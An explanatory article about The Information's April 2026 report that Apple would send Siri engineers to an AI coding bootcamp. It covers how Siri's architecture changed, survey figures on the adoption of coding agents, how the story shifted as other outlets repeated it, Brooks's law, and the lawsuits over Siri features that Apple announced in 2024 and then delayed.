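# Apple's AI coding bootcamp for Siri engineers

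## Siri, Apple's yearly release schedule and AI coding tools

*Apple Sends Siri Staffers to Coding 'Bootcamp'*, published by The Information on 15 April 2026, reported that Apple planned to send a significant part of its Siri staff to a multi-week bootcamp to learn to program with AI. One source put the group at fewer than 200 people, out of a staff in the hundreds. Apple was due to show a long-delayed new Siri at a conference about two months later.

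### How the older Siri handled a request

Siri takes a spoken or typed request and either carries it out or answers it. People use it to call a contact, set a timer, check the weather or start a song without touching the screen. Apple launched it with the iPhone 4s in October 2011 and has since added it to its tablets, computers, watches and speakers.

For most of that time Siri worked by sorting requests into known types. Speech recognition first turned the sound into text. *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant*, by Chen, Sagar and colleagues at Apple (2019), describes the steps that followed. A classifier assigned the text to one of more than 60 subject areas, called domains. "Call Chris" went to Phone, "Play Hello from Adele" to Music, and "What time does Starbucks close" to LocalBusiness. A second program then labelled each word by its role,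 marking "Chris" as the person to call. The last step combined the domain and the labels into an "intent", a structured record of what the user wanted, and passed it to the part of Siri that performs actions.

Such a record looks much like a line of code. Another Apple team, Aas, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Assistant Language Understanding On Device*, described the language system of an assistant that they did not name. It turns the request "Please create fishing trip alarm on Sundays" into this:

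`Alarm.create(name="Fishing trip", recurrence=DateTime(dayOfWeek=Sunday))`

Ordinary software takes over from there. The clock app receives a name and a day of the week and sets the alarm, without processing the sentence itself. Apps from other companies worked the same way. Apple explains in its guidelines for app designers that Siri processes the language and passes the app an intent. The app then fills in any missing details, confirms them and carries out the action. When Apple first opened Siri to outside apps in 2016, it allowed only a few kinds of task, including messages, payments, internet calls and ride bookings.

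The method is predictable, but it can only handle requests that Apple's engineers have provided for. Chen and colleagues give "Book me a hotel this weekend on the planet Mars" as an example of a request that the system could not deal with even in principle. The classifier also got more ordinary requests wrong, such as "Spell volume", probably because it shares a word with both "Increase volume", which belongs to Settings, and "Spell squawk", which belongs to Dictionary. The team trained the classifier on about 870,000 example requests. To improve it or add a new domain, they needed more examples that people had labeled by hand, a process the team described as slow and expensive.

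Assistants of this kind also handled follow-up requests poorly. Aas and colleagues describe a user who asks for a 2 pm alarm, gets it, and then says to call it "study time". The assistant asks what the user would like to update, because it has not connected "it" with the alarm. Many assistants also stored a request as a flat list of blanks and their values. "Send a message to all the attendees in my next meeting" does not fit such a list, because the software must look up the meeting before it can identify the recipients. The 2023 design was meant to fix both faults while keeping the structured records.

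### An assistant built on a language model

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large amount of text that produces text or code in reply to a request. It produces this output one token at a time, and a token is often a fragment of a word. At each step, the model estimates which token is likely to come next, given all the text so far, and adds one.

An assistant built on such a model does not need to sort each request into a domain first. The software gives the model the user's words, the conversation so far and a description of the actions available on the device. The model writes either an answer or an instruction to run one of those actions. The "study time" request becomes much easier to handle because the model's input includes the earlier exchange about the alarm. The assistant can also fulfill a request that no engineer foresaw if some combination of the available actions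 is enough.

Apple presented an assistant of this kind, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. Apple (2026) called it "an entirely new version of Siri" and said its abilities include general knowledge, the use of a person's own information and awareness of what is on the screen. It runs on models that Apple calls Apple Foundation Models, partly on the device and partly on servers, according to Apple's announcement as reprinted in 01net's *Apple introduces Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant*. MacRumors' *Siri Engineers Sent to AI Coding Bootcamp* (2026) noted in April that Apple had also made a deal with Google to power Siri with its Gemini models.

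The change makes Siri somewhat less predictable. A program that matches fixed phrases always responds to the same phrase with the same action, whereas a language model chooses among actions based on their descriptions and can choose the wrong one. *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26* (Gubarenko, 2026) contains notes from a November 2026 session in which Apple engineers discussed this with outside developers. An app may offer Siri AI at most 40 actions, and the engineers advised offering only as many as users need. They said Apple does not automatically give the new assistant every action that apps had already defined for the older system because obvious requests might work while unusual wordings failed. Developers have to switch on each action, and Apple wants them to run evaluations first, in which they give the assistant a fixed set of requests and score the results.

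By April 2026, Apple had still not released the more capable Siri it had promised as part of iOS 18, its 2024 iPhone software.

### Apple's software year

Apple updates the software on all its devices on a yearly schedule. It previews the new versions at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC) in June, issues test versions, called betas, over the summer, and releases the finished software in September. The schedule is regular enough that MacRumors could give the date of the 2026 preview and the month of the release in advance.

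On 8 June 2026, Apple "previewed its upcoming software releases" (*WWDC26*, 2026). iClarified's *Apple Introduces Siri AI With Personal Context and Onscreen Awareness* (2026) reported that app developers could start testing Siri AI that day on iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro headset. Apple Watch support would come in a later test version. Other users would get Siri AI later in the year, still as a beta. The public release followed on 14 September, when Apple published one notice for the new system software and another for Siri AI.

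A feature that Apple shows in June is therefore unfinished, and in 2026 it still had 14 weeks of testing and repair to go. This matters when judging how strange the bootcamp's timing was. The preview came a little under eight weeks after the news report, and a course of several weeks would take up much of that time. The public release came five months after the report, so engineers who left for training in the second half of April could return with most of the summer's work still to do.

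### Three ways to program with AI

Programming languages are text, so a language model can produce both code and prose. Programmers use language models in three main ways, which differ in how much of the work the person hands over. Suppose a programmer maintains an alarm app whose alarms ring an hour late after the clocks change in spring.

Completion is the oldest of the three. The programmer opens the right file and starts typing a correction, and the tool suggests the rest of the line in grey, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Apple added a completion feature to the 2026 version of Xcode, its application for writing software, and the feature runs on the programmer's Mac, according to Tech Times' *WWDC 2026* (2026). Completion saves typing, but the programmer must already know where the fault is and roughly how to fix it.

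The programmer pastes the code that calculates the alarm time into a chat window and asks why the result is an hour out. Working only from the pasted code, the chatbot replies with an explanation and a corrected version. The programmer copies the correction back, runs the app and returns with another question if the fault persists. This is still common. JetBrains Research's *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) found that 28% of professional developers used ChatGPT's chatbot for programming at work in January 2026.

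A coding agent is a language model that reads a project's files, changes them, runs commands and acts on the results. A programmer might tell it that alarms ring an hour late after the clocks change, and ask it to find the cause, fix it and add a test. The agent would search the project for the code that handles time zones, edit it, run the app's tests, try again if they fail, and leave a finished change for the programmer to check. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the industry's move from "autofill-style code completion" to systems that manage a wide range of development tasks. The Information named two agents in its April report, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to the passage quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple to send Siri engineers to multi-week AI coding bootcamp*.

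Agents also cost more to run. Companies that sell language models often charge by the token, for both the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. Suppose a million tokens cost $5. A question in a chat window that uses 2,000 tokens then costs one cent. An agent may take 40 steps to do a task, with 50,000 tokens of code and earlier results going into the model at each step, for a total of two million tokens, or $10. Discounts for repeated text narrow the gap, but the bill still grows as engineers hand over more work. Companies have begun to move away from fixed monthly subscriptions for the same reason. In the spring of 2026, GitHub announced usage charges on top of the subscription for Copilot, its widely used coding assistant, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

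### How common coding agents had become

Both agents were new when Apple made its plan. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex that spring. Between April and June 2025, only about 3% of professional developers used Claude Code at work, according to JetBrains Research, the research arm of a company that makes programming software. JetBrains Research also has later figures from before and after the April 2026 news report. The January figures come from the already cited survey of more than 10,000 developers, and the summer figures come from its *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on more than 15,000.

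| Share of professional developers using the tool at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI | 18% | 12% |

In the United States, where most of Apple's engineers work, Claude Code had reached 47% by the summer. JetBrains Research found that 90% of professional developers used any AI agent at work at least weekly, and 68% did so daily.

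Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found a much lower share. It polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026, within weeks of the news from Apple, and 59% used AI agents at work. That was still nearly double the 31% in its 2025 survey, and daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. Including other professions does not explain the gap with JetBrains, because the share was also 59% among full-stack developers, who build both the visible and the hidden parts of an application. The later date of the JetBrains survey may explain some of the gap, and the choice of respondents probably explains more. JetBrains, which also sells coding agents, set quotas by region and weighted its answers to resemble the world's developers. Stack Overflow recruits for its yearly survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list, so its respondents are not a random sample,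 as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions. Both companies found that a majority used agents, but the exact share is uncertain.

Programmers used AI widely but did not hand everything over to it. In the April poll, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself. Stack Overflow's yearly survey had more than 30,000 respondents. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that developers who worked with AI mainly used it to write code in areas they already knew (67%) and to find faults (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy software or run it in production. The survey also found that 79% wanted to improve their AI skills, while 52% were learning new coding skills.

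## What The Information reported on 15 April 2026

Aaron Tilley and Amir Efrati wrote the April article for The Information, a subscription news site that covers technology companies. The sites that repeated the story cited no sources of their own, so this article is the only source for the claim that Apple planned a bootcamp.

### The claims and their sources

Tilley and Efrati attributed the plan to "people familiar with the team" and gave no names or job titles. At least two people therefore told them that Apple would send part of its Siri staff to a several-week course on coding with AI. Reporters use that phrase for anyone from the manager who approved a plan to a former colleague who heard about it secondhand. It also doesn't show whether the sources learned of the plan independently or from the same person.

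The number of trainees has weaker support. Only one of the sources gave a figure, saying the group "is expected to be less than 200", which is a forecast and sets only an upper limit. The sources collectively put the whole Siri staff only "in the hundreds".

The Information reported that Apple "plans to send" the engineers to the bootcamp, although its headline described Apple as already sending them. MacRumors went further, with a headline describing the engineers as "Sent". As of 15 April, nobody had reported that any engineer had started the course.

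According to a passage 9to5Mac quoted from The Information, the bootcamp would "leave around 60 members of the core Siri development team" at work, along with another 60 people who evaluate Siri. The evaluators check how Siri handles users' commands and whether it meets Apple's safety standards. The quoted sentences do not attribute either figure to a source. Having as many evaluators as developers is plausible for an assistant built on a language model, which can take the wrong action.

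The Information wrote that the bootcamp "suggests that Apple feels" part of the Siri organisation needs to improve its skills. This is the reporters' own inference, and a reasonable one, but nobody at Apple is on record giving it as the motive. The Information also wrote that coding agents let experienced developers produce far more code than before, and that some other teams at Apple had set aside large budgets for Claude Code.

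MacRumors also quoted the article as saying that the Siri team has a "reputation as a laggard inside Apple". This describes colleagues' opinion of the team, and none of the sites that repeated it gave a figure for how many Siri engineers used coding agents or how much work they finished compared with other teams. It is also unclear what the team was slow at. MacRumors put the phrase next to the point about AI coding tools, so a reader would take it to mean that the team was slow to adopt them. The Decoder's *Apple sends Siri developers to AI coding bootcamp* instead described a team that colleagues had seen as sluggish for years and that had fallen behind developments such as ChatGPT. heise's *Apple sends Siri developers to AI bootcamp* also reported talk of bloated structures.

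The Siri team's poor reputation predates the April report. In 2023, more than three dozen former Apple employees spoke to Wayne Ma, also of The Information, about the company's work on AI. According to MacRumors' summary of his article, *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts* (2023), people inside Apple "widely derided" Siri for how little it could do and how slowly it improved, and by 2018 the team had "devolved into a mess" of turf battles. The former employees may have left with grievances, but they are a much broader base than the handful of unnamed people behind the April report. Their account also predates Claude Code and Codex by about two years, so the team's poor reputation did not begin with a failure to use coding agents.

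### How much of the team would leave

If the trainees, the 60 developers and the 60 evaluators make up the whole Siri organisation, Apple meant to send roughly 56% to 62% of it to the bootcamp. The lower figure assumes 150 trainees out of 270 people, and the higher one assumes just under 200 out of about 320.

The passages that outlets quoted from the article don't confirm that these three groups include all of Siri's staff. Such an organisation usually also has managers, designers and people who prepare training data, and the article may have left them out. If Siri had 500 staff, fewer than 200 trainees would be less than 40% of them. Both that share and 62% fit the reporters' wording, a "significant chunk" of a group in the hundreds, so 62% is best treated as a maximum.

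The share could be higher among programmers alone. The article describes the people going to the bootcamp as programmers, and the 60 who stay as members of the core development team. If all the trainees came from that team, it would have had up to about 260 members and would lose roughly 77% of them for the length of the course. However, some trainees may have worked on tools or testing instead.

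### How the story changed as it spread

Other outlets soon turned the upper limit on the number of trainees into an estimate. AppleInsider wrote "just under 200", and iGeeksBlog's *Apple pushes Siri engineers into AI coding bootcamp* wrote "nearly 200". A headline on the link-sharing site Ben's Bites, *Apple plans to send ~200 people from its Siri team*, dropped the limit. Cult of Mac's *Why Apple is sending Siri developers to AI coding bootcamp* said Apple was sending "hundreds of employees". The writer may have confused the trainees with the whole Siri staff, which the sources put in the hundreds. Shopifreaks' *Apple is sending hundreds of Siri programmers to an AI coding bootcamp* (2026) has "hundreds" in the headline but fewer than 200 in the text.

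In the sentence that 9to5Mac quoted, the bootcamp leaves around 60 core developers, which most naturally means that they keep working while the others attend. MacRumors read it that way and wrote that the 60 would work on Siri "while employees attend". The Decoder and heise made a more serious change, writing that around 60 people would stay on the core team after the bootcamp.

If the 60 are the people working during the course, the Siri team is short-handed only for a few weeks. If they are the people left after it, Apple is cutting its core development team to 60, and it is unknown what will happen to up to 200 newly trained engineers. heise took the second reading and wrote that Apple apparently planned a smaller, more effective team.

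*Apple sends Siri developers to boot camp*, from the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, shows how the meaning can change in retelling. It credits 9to5Mac as its source and follows that article closely. But where 9to5Mac wrote that the bootcamp would "leave around 60" developers, dev.ua wrote that about 60 people "will remain" on the team "after the training". It put the words about who remains in quotation marks, as if they were The Information's own. A hurried reader could take the English phrasing either way, and the writer or translator had to choose one meaning. It is unclear whether The Decoder and heise made the same mistake or relied on another sentence in The Information's article. The wording that 9to5Mac quoted directly is better evidence, and it favours MacRumors' version.

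Other sites changed details of the course. *Apple sends Siri engineers to AI coding boot camp* (Milan, 2026) described the several-week course as "multi-day". iGeeksBlog called it "internal" and added that staff would rotate through training, which would mean fewer people were away at once. No other outlet reported a rotation. 9to5Mac, working from the same article, wrote that it was unclear whether Apple would run the course itself or bring in outside partners or AI companies.

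AppleInsider called it a "vibecoding" bootcamp. Vibe coding usually means describing a program to a language model and accepting the code it writes with little or no checking. Nothing in the quoted passages suggests that Apple wanted its engineers to work that way. AppleInsider also wrote that agents reportedly help Apple's employees produce more code, but in the passage that 9to5Mac quoted, the claim is about experienced software developers in general.

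The Decoder presented Claude Code and Codex as examples of the tools the engineers would learn, but the quoted passage names them as examples of what had changed the programming profession. The bootcamp may well have taught both, given that Apple teams were already paying for Claude Code, but nobody reported that it did. Cult of Mac gave its own explanation for the bootcamp, that Apple wanted to retrain its employees rather than rely on new hires.

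### What nobody published

None of these accounts gives the curriculum, the teacher, the start date or the exact length of the course. "Multi-week" could mean two weeks, which from 15 April would have had everyone back by early May, or eight, which would have run past the June preview. If Apple's own experienced engineers taught the course, it would have taken them away from their work as well.

The most useful missing fact is how Apple chose the trainees. It could have picked people whose parts of the new Siri were finished, people whose managers thought them weak, or everyone it could spare. Each would suggest a different purpose for the bootcamp, and the rest of the evidence fits all three.

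None of the outlets carried a comment from Apple, and heise noted that the company stays silent on internal matters of this kind, so nobody could officially confirm the leak. Apple's silence is weak evidence either way, because a company that never discusses staff training would not comment on a story about it, whether true or false.

### Reactions and the question of timing

Readers of Apple news sites mostly responded with jokes. Under the MacRumors article, the comment with the most votes (77) called the news a "great sign" and predicted that Siri would not be ready in two months. Another, with 45 votes, said the new Siri would arrive just in time for the iPhone 16 Pro to become "Vintage", Apple's label for products it stopped selling more than five years ago. One reader imagined asking Siri what vibe coding is, and another replied that Siri would call "Viba Coda". The comments show how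 little trust Siri had left among people who follow Apple closely enough to comment on a news site, but the commenters had no inside knowledge of the project.

The comment in second place, with 65 votes, was "First, they should teach them to code. Then, code with AI." The joke plays on the wording of the news. A coding bootcamp is usually a short course that turns beginners into programmers, and Tilley and Efrati wrote that Apple was sending its people "back to coding school", although the trainees were already professional programmers. The joke also has a serious point, because someone has to judge whether a model's code is correct, and a person who programs badly will judge it badly. Tilley and Efrati credit the gains from coding agents to experienced developers.

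The share of working time the team would lose to the course depends heavily on which deadline matters. If 200 of 320 people left immediately for three weeks, the team would lose 600 person-weeks. That is 24% of the about 2,460 person-weeks the whole team had between 15 April and the preview on 8 June, or 9% of what it had before the public release on 14 September. Both percentages would be lower for a larger organisation or a shorter course.

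Many people took the timing as a sign of trouble, reasoning that a team on schedule would not send away more than half of its people just before its most closely watched presentation in years. heise wrote that the report suggested the modernisation needed much more work than expected. But a team in trouble has even less reason to send people away, and a manager who fears missing a date in June normally cancels training. The timing suggests trouble only if Apple's managers believed either that the engineers were contributing very little, or that they would return soon enough to make up the lost weeks, though the benefits of such a course take time to appear. Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June as planned, which counts against the idea that the project was near collapse in April, although a preview can hide a great deal of unfinished work.

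heise also offered the opposite explanation: the work needed for iOS 27, the 2026 iPhone software, might have been largely complete, with part of the team already looking to the next steps. Software teams often restrict changes before a major demonstration, because any change can break something that worked the day before. The work shifts towards testing and repair, and engineers who build new features have less to do. Keeping 60 people on evaluation fits this picture.

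Its weak point is that the people who wrote a piece of code usually repair it fastest. Siri AI still had a summer of testing ahead, with many new parts that could fail. Waiting until October would have been safer for the release. But Apple's yearly schedule has no quiet period, since work on the next version follows each release. Waiting also had a drawback, because programmers elsewhere were adopting these tools very quickly.

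The Information suggested a third explanation by calling the bootcamp the "Latest Shakeup For Organization" in its headline. This places the bootcamp among the management changes that began when Apple took Siri away from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, in March 2025, as Fortune reported. New managers often want to change how a team works, and a compulsory course is one way to do it, but nobody reported that this one was compulsory.

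heise's version, in which Apple wants a permanently smaller team, needs more than that. It depends on reading the 60 developers as those who remain after the course, and the quoted sentence does not support that reading well. It would also be odd to spend several weeks training people in order to let them go, unless the course was partly a test. Apple did cut roughly 200 jobs related to Siri and its Vision Pro headset in August, according to Oreskovic (2026), but that total includes a team that worked on Vision Pro games. The resemblance to "less than 200" trainees is no evidence that they were the same people.

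The explanation that requires the fewest unreported facts is that Apple was retraining people the project could spare. It assumes the course was simply meant as training, and it explains why Apple kept developers and evaluators back. It is also compatible with the second explanation, since new management may well be the reason the course happened at all. Serious trouble is the weakest explanation of the three, because it leaves unclear why managers under pressure would choose a remedy that makes the next few weeks harder.

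### Brooks's law

Brooks's law might seem to support the timing of the bootcamp. Frederick Brooks stated it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), drawing on his experience managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." If adding people slows a late project, removing some might speed it up, and Apple could help the new Siri by sending engineers to the bootcamp.

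Brooks had three reasons for the rule. Newcomers have to learn the code from the people already doing the work, someone has to divide the remaining tasks again among more people, and more people have to keep one another informed. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190.

For example, a team of ten engineers has five weeks of work left, or 50 person-weeks. Their manager adds five newcomers, who need four weeks to learn the code. During those weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one experienced engineer's time, so the team does the work of 7.5 people and finishes 30 person-weeks. All fifteen engineers then finish the remaining 20 person-weeks in one and a third weeks. The project ends after 5.3 weeks, about two working days later than it would have without the newcomers.

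If ten weeks of work had been left at the start, the same five newcomers would have helped the project finish more than a week early. Whether the rule holds therefore depends on how much time newcomers have to make up for the time spent teaching them. Brooks himself called the rule an outrageous oversimplification.

In the reverse case, the same ten engineers have five weeks of work left, and the manager sends five of them on a three-week course. The five who stay finish 15 of the 50 person-weeks in that time. After the others return, all ten need three and a half weeks to finish the remaining 35, if they work no faster than before. The project ends after 6.5 weeks, a week and a half late. If the course made no one faster, the five who stayed would have had to work twice as fast during it to avoid any delay.

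The two cases differ because the absent engineers already know the code. The project spent time training them long ago, and sending them away does not recover that time. It only reduces the work of coordination. The number of possible pairs falls from 51,040 among 320 people to 7,140 among 120, but the real saving is far smaller because engineers in a large organisation work in small groups and never deal with most of their colleagues. Somebody also has to look after the absent engineers' code while they are away.

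Sending people away could still speed up a project if they were slowing it down, for example by making changes that others had to repair. The talk of bloat at Siri roughly implies this, and Shopifreaks also mentioned "organizational bloat" in its summary. But this defence would need evidence about the Siri team itself, which Brooks's law does not provide, and nobody has published any beyond the team's reputation.

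Brooks's law bears on the choice between retraining and hiring. If Apple wanted more Siri engineers who could work with coding agents, it could hire them or train its existing staff. New hires in April would have had to learn Siri's code from the 60 developers who could least spare the time, which is the situation Brooks described. The existing staff only had to learn the tools. This is a good argument for training them, but it applied equally in October.

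## The Siri upgrade Apple announced in 2024 and could not deliver

In April 2026, Siri's engineers were working on Apple's second attempt at much the same assistant. Apple had announced the first version in June 2024, advertised it with a new iPhone that autumn, and postponed it the following March.

### The promise of June 2024

On 10 June 2024, at WWDC, Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple (2024) described three new abilities for Siri. It would use personal context, the information in a user's messages, emails and apps, to answer questions such as "When is Mom's flight landing?" With onscreen awareness, it would act on what was on the screen, so a user who had just received a friend's new address could say "Add this address to his contact card." Siri would also carry out hundreds of new actions in and across apps, such as finding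 the photos from Saturday's barbecue and sending them to a friend.

Apple was vague about dates. It said Apple Intelligence would arrive as a beta that autumn and that "some features" would follow over the next year, but it did not name those features. The announcement used the future tense for Siri's new actions in the main text ("will be able to") but the present tense in a picture caption ("Siri can now").

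Apple then promoted these features with the iPhone 16, released in September 2024. One commercial showed the actor Bella Ramsey using the new Siri, according to *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval* (Clarkson, Danitz, King and colleagues, 2026), a court filing by lawyers for iPhone buyers. Apple's website listed the Siri features under the heading "Available Now".

An advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, reviewed that heading. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) reports that the watchdog found the heading unsupported for several other features that Apple released between October 2024 and March 2025, such as image generation. The watchdog did not review the Siri claims, because Apple had by then changed its materials and permanently withdrawn a video called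 "More Personal Siri". Clarkson and colleagues told the court that the watchdog had found the heading misleading about Siri too, which goes further than the watchdog's own summary. Apple disagreed with the findings on the released features but agreed to follow the recommendations.

### The delay and the lawsuits

On 7 March 2025 an Apple spokeswoman told John Gruber, who writes the blog Daring Fireball, that the more personal Siri would take "longer than we thought" and that Apple expected to release it "in the coming year". Gruber printed the whole statement in *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). He took "year" to mean Apple's software year, which would move the features from iOS 18 to the next version. He had half expected the delay because the test versions of iOS 18.4 did not contain the features. Apple then withdrew its advertisements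 for them after running them for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple on 19 March. Seven similar cases followed, and in July the lawyers combined them into one complaint with 69 named plaintiffs, who argued that they would have paid less for their phones, or not bought them, if they had known the features were missing. Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had said from the outset that they would arrive over time. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to U.S. Class Action Lawsuit Over Delayed Siri Features* (2025) reported that Apple's lawyers counted only two delayed Siri features, personal context and controls inside apps. The lawyers left out onscreen awareness, which BBB National Programs listed alongside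 the other two.

The two sides reached a settlement in principle in December 2025 and filed it on 5 May 2026, about three weeks after the news of the bootcamp. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to people who bought an iPhone 16, or one of two iPhone 15 models, in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. Each valid claim would bring $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people claimed. After the maximum legal fees and estimated costs, roughly $174 million would remain, enough to pay $25 each for about 19% of the roughly 37 million phones covered.

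The US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) makes no finding on the merits, and Apple admits no liability. The court has since brought the final hearing forward from September to 24 February 2027, according to PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected*. In Berg's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (2026), an Apple spokesperson said the company had settled "to stay focused on doing what we do best".

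Shareholders have sued separately, claiming that Apple misled them about Siri's progress. Apple says there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac. Both sides have finished their written arguments on whether the judge should dismiss the case, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents investors.

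The buyers' lawyers probably know more than any journalist about how far along the software was in June 2024. Clarkson and colleagues read tens of thousands of pages of Apple's technical, marketing and internal documents, and obtained sworn testimony from its staff. A trial might have made some of this public. Without one, the main public evidence on what went wrong is an interview with an Apple executive and the recollections of former employees.

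### Apple's explanation: two architectures

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, gave that interview to two technology journalists in June 2025. He said in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) that Apple had planned two versions of the new Siri's architecture, the design that determines which part of the software does what. Version one (V1) was working shortly before the 2024 conference, and Apple had "high confidence" that it could release it by December or, failing that, by spring. Engineers then spent months connecting it to more app actions and improving its search. The results never reached the quality Apple wanted, and in the spring of 2025 Apple decided to move to version two (V2), "a deeper end-to-end architecture".

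*Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025) also reported that Apple had been building V1 and V2 at the same time. Federighi denied that the company had started over. He called V1 "sort of half" of V2, which extended the same design "across the entire Siri experience". In June 2025, V2 was running inside Apple but not yet well enough. Federighi refused to give a release date, though Apple confirmed that it would be in 2026.

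Federighi did not describe V1's parts in detail, but if the new design covered only half of Siri, the older command system presumably still handled the rest. Such a hybrid lets engineers leave the older system alone, since it already sets timers and makes calls reliably, and add a language model for the requests it cannot handle. Another program then has to route each request to the right one.

Some requests, such as "Set an alarm for an hour before Mom's flight lands", need both systems. A classifier of the kind that Chen and colleagues described might detect the alarm and send the request to the clock, which can't set it without a time. The language model could look up the flight, but it would not receive the request. Engineers can add a rule for alarms that mention flights, but then they need another for reminders that mention meetings, and another for messages that mention photos. Follow-ups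 are awkward too, because if the user adds "make it half an hour earlier", whichever system receives those words needs a record of what the other one has just done.

A request that reaches the right system can still fail. Gruber gave the example of "When is Mom's flight landing?" To answer, Siri has to find the flight in the user's emails or messages, recognise that the question is about a current trip and not one from 2019, and then check the flight's live status. A mistake at any step makes the answer wrong, and the user may not notice until too late. Gruber imagined someone who trusts Siri's arrival time and reaches the airport three hours after the plane lands.

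Errors add up when a request takes several steps. If a request takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Robby Walker, who ran Siri under Giannandrea, told staff in March 2025 that the delayed features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Willison (2025). A five-step request would match those figures if each step succeeded 92% to 96% of the time, so a system can do each step fairly well and still fail one request in three. Even at 80%, a person who asked one such question a day would get about six bad results a month. It is unclear which requests Apple counted, so Walker's figures are only a rough guide.

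An end-to-end design replaces the two systems with one model that can both look up the flight and set the alarm. Errors can still accumulate, since the model can pick the wrong email. The model also has to handle timers and phone calls, and users will expect it to be at least as reliable as the Siri they already had. V2 was therefore the larger project, which may be why Apple tried to release V1 first.

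### What former employees described

Two months before Federighi's interview, Wayne Ma of The Information had published a different explanation. He reported that the Siri team could not settle on the basic technology. One plan called for two language models, nicknamed Mini Mouse and Mighty Mouse. The small one would run on the iPhone and set alarms, while the large one would run on servers and do harder jobs, such as booking an Uber to the user's next meeting. Siri's leaders then decided to build a single large model for everything. Siri would have had to run on servers, although Apple had earlier tried to move most of it onto the device for privacy. According to heise online's *Siri chaos*, which summarised the article, Apple later split the model in two again. The changes frustrated staff, and some left.

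The story of the two mice comes from one former employee, but over half a dozen people who had worked in Giannandrea's AI group blamed poor leadership for its problems, according to a passage quoted by 9to5Mac. They said Walker in particular lacked ambition and was unwilling to take risks. His team had worked on small improvements, such as letting people wake Siri without saying "Hey" first. Tsai (2025) reprinted Gruber's comment that Walker had concentrated on "one or two nice trees" and missed the state of the forest. Giannandrea thought that better training data and better collection of answers from the web could fix Siri, according to iDrop News' *New Report Exposes Internal Turmoil Behind Apple's AI-Powered Siri Failure*.

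Apple's AI group, called AI/ML, had poor relations with the rest of the company. Futurism reported that engineers outside the group nicknamed it "AIMLess", and iDrop News mentions conflicts over its higher pay, faster promotions, longer holidays and shorter hours. This resentment could damage the product. The new Siri had to search Mail and Messages and operate apps that other teams had written, so the AI group needed those teams' help.

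### Where the accounts conflict

Sources disagree most about the June 2024 demonstration. Ulanoff understood from the interview that Apple's videos showed V1 working. According to heise online's summary of Ma's article, some of the features in the video were not real, including the retrieval of flight information from emails. Bloomberg took a middle position, describing the technology in autumn 2024 as a "barely working prototype", as quoted in Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*.

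These versions can be partly reconciled, since V1 may have handled some chosen requests while the flight answer was only a mock-up. Walker's figures suggest that the features worked more often than not by March 2025, so Apple had built something by then, but the figures reflect nine more months of work and do not show what existed in June. If the flight feature was a mock-up, calling V1 "working" was generous, because Apple had chosen that example to explain personal context.

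Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Federighi spoke three months after the first buyers sued, when admitting that the demonstration was staged could have cost Apple a great deal of money. He also led the software group, which had just taken Siri from the AI group. The former employees were unnamed and may have left unhappy. But they were criticising the leaders of their own former group, so rivalry between departments does not explain what they told Ma.

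Federighi's and the former employees' explanations for the delay can both be true. Federighi said the design had reached its limits, and the former employees said managers kept changing it. The move from V1 to V2 may be one of the changes they complained about. It was probably separate from the argument over where the models would run, because V2 concerned how much of Siri the new design would cover.

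Federighi's account does not fully explain why Apple announced V1's features when it already knew that it ultimately wanted V2. He said that the world wanted a complete picture of Apple's thinking on AI. Gruber believed that Apple would have waited until the 2025 conference if not for the industry's "mania" for generative AI. If he was right, the failure was partly the result of a decision about publicity, which left the engineers with a deadline they were unlikely to meet.

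### New managers and departures

Apple changed Siri's management before either account appeared. On 20 March 2025 it told staff that Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset, would take over Siri and report to Federighi. *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to develop products. *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* (Gurman, 2025) reported that by late April Rockwell was replacing much of Siri's management with his deputies from the Vision Pro team. Giannandrea was about to lose Apple's robotics team as well.

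He kept the group that built Apple's underlying language models, so for most of 2025 one executive was responsible for Siri and another for the models it needed. The change put Siri closer to the teams that wrote Apple's apps but further from the people who trained the models.

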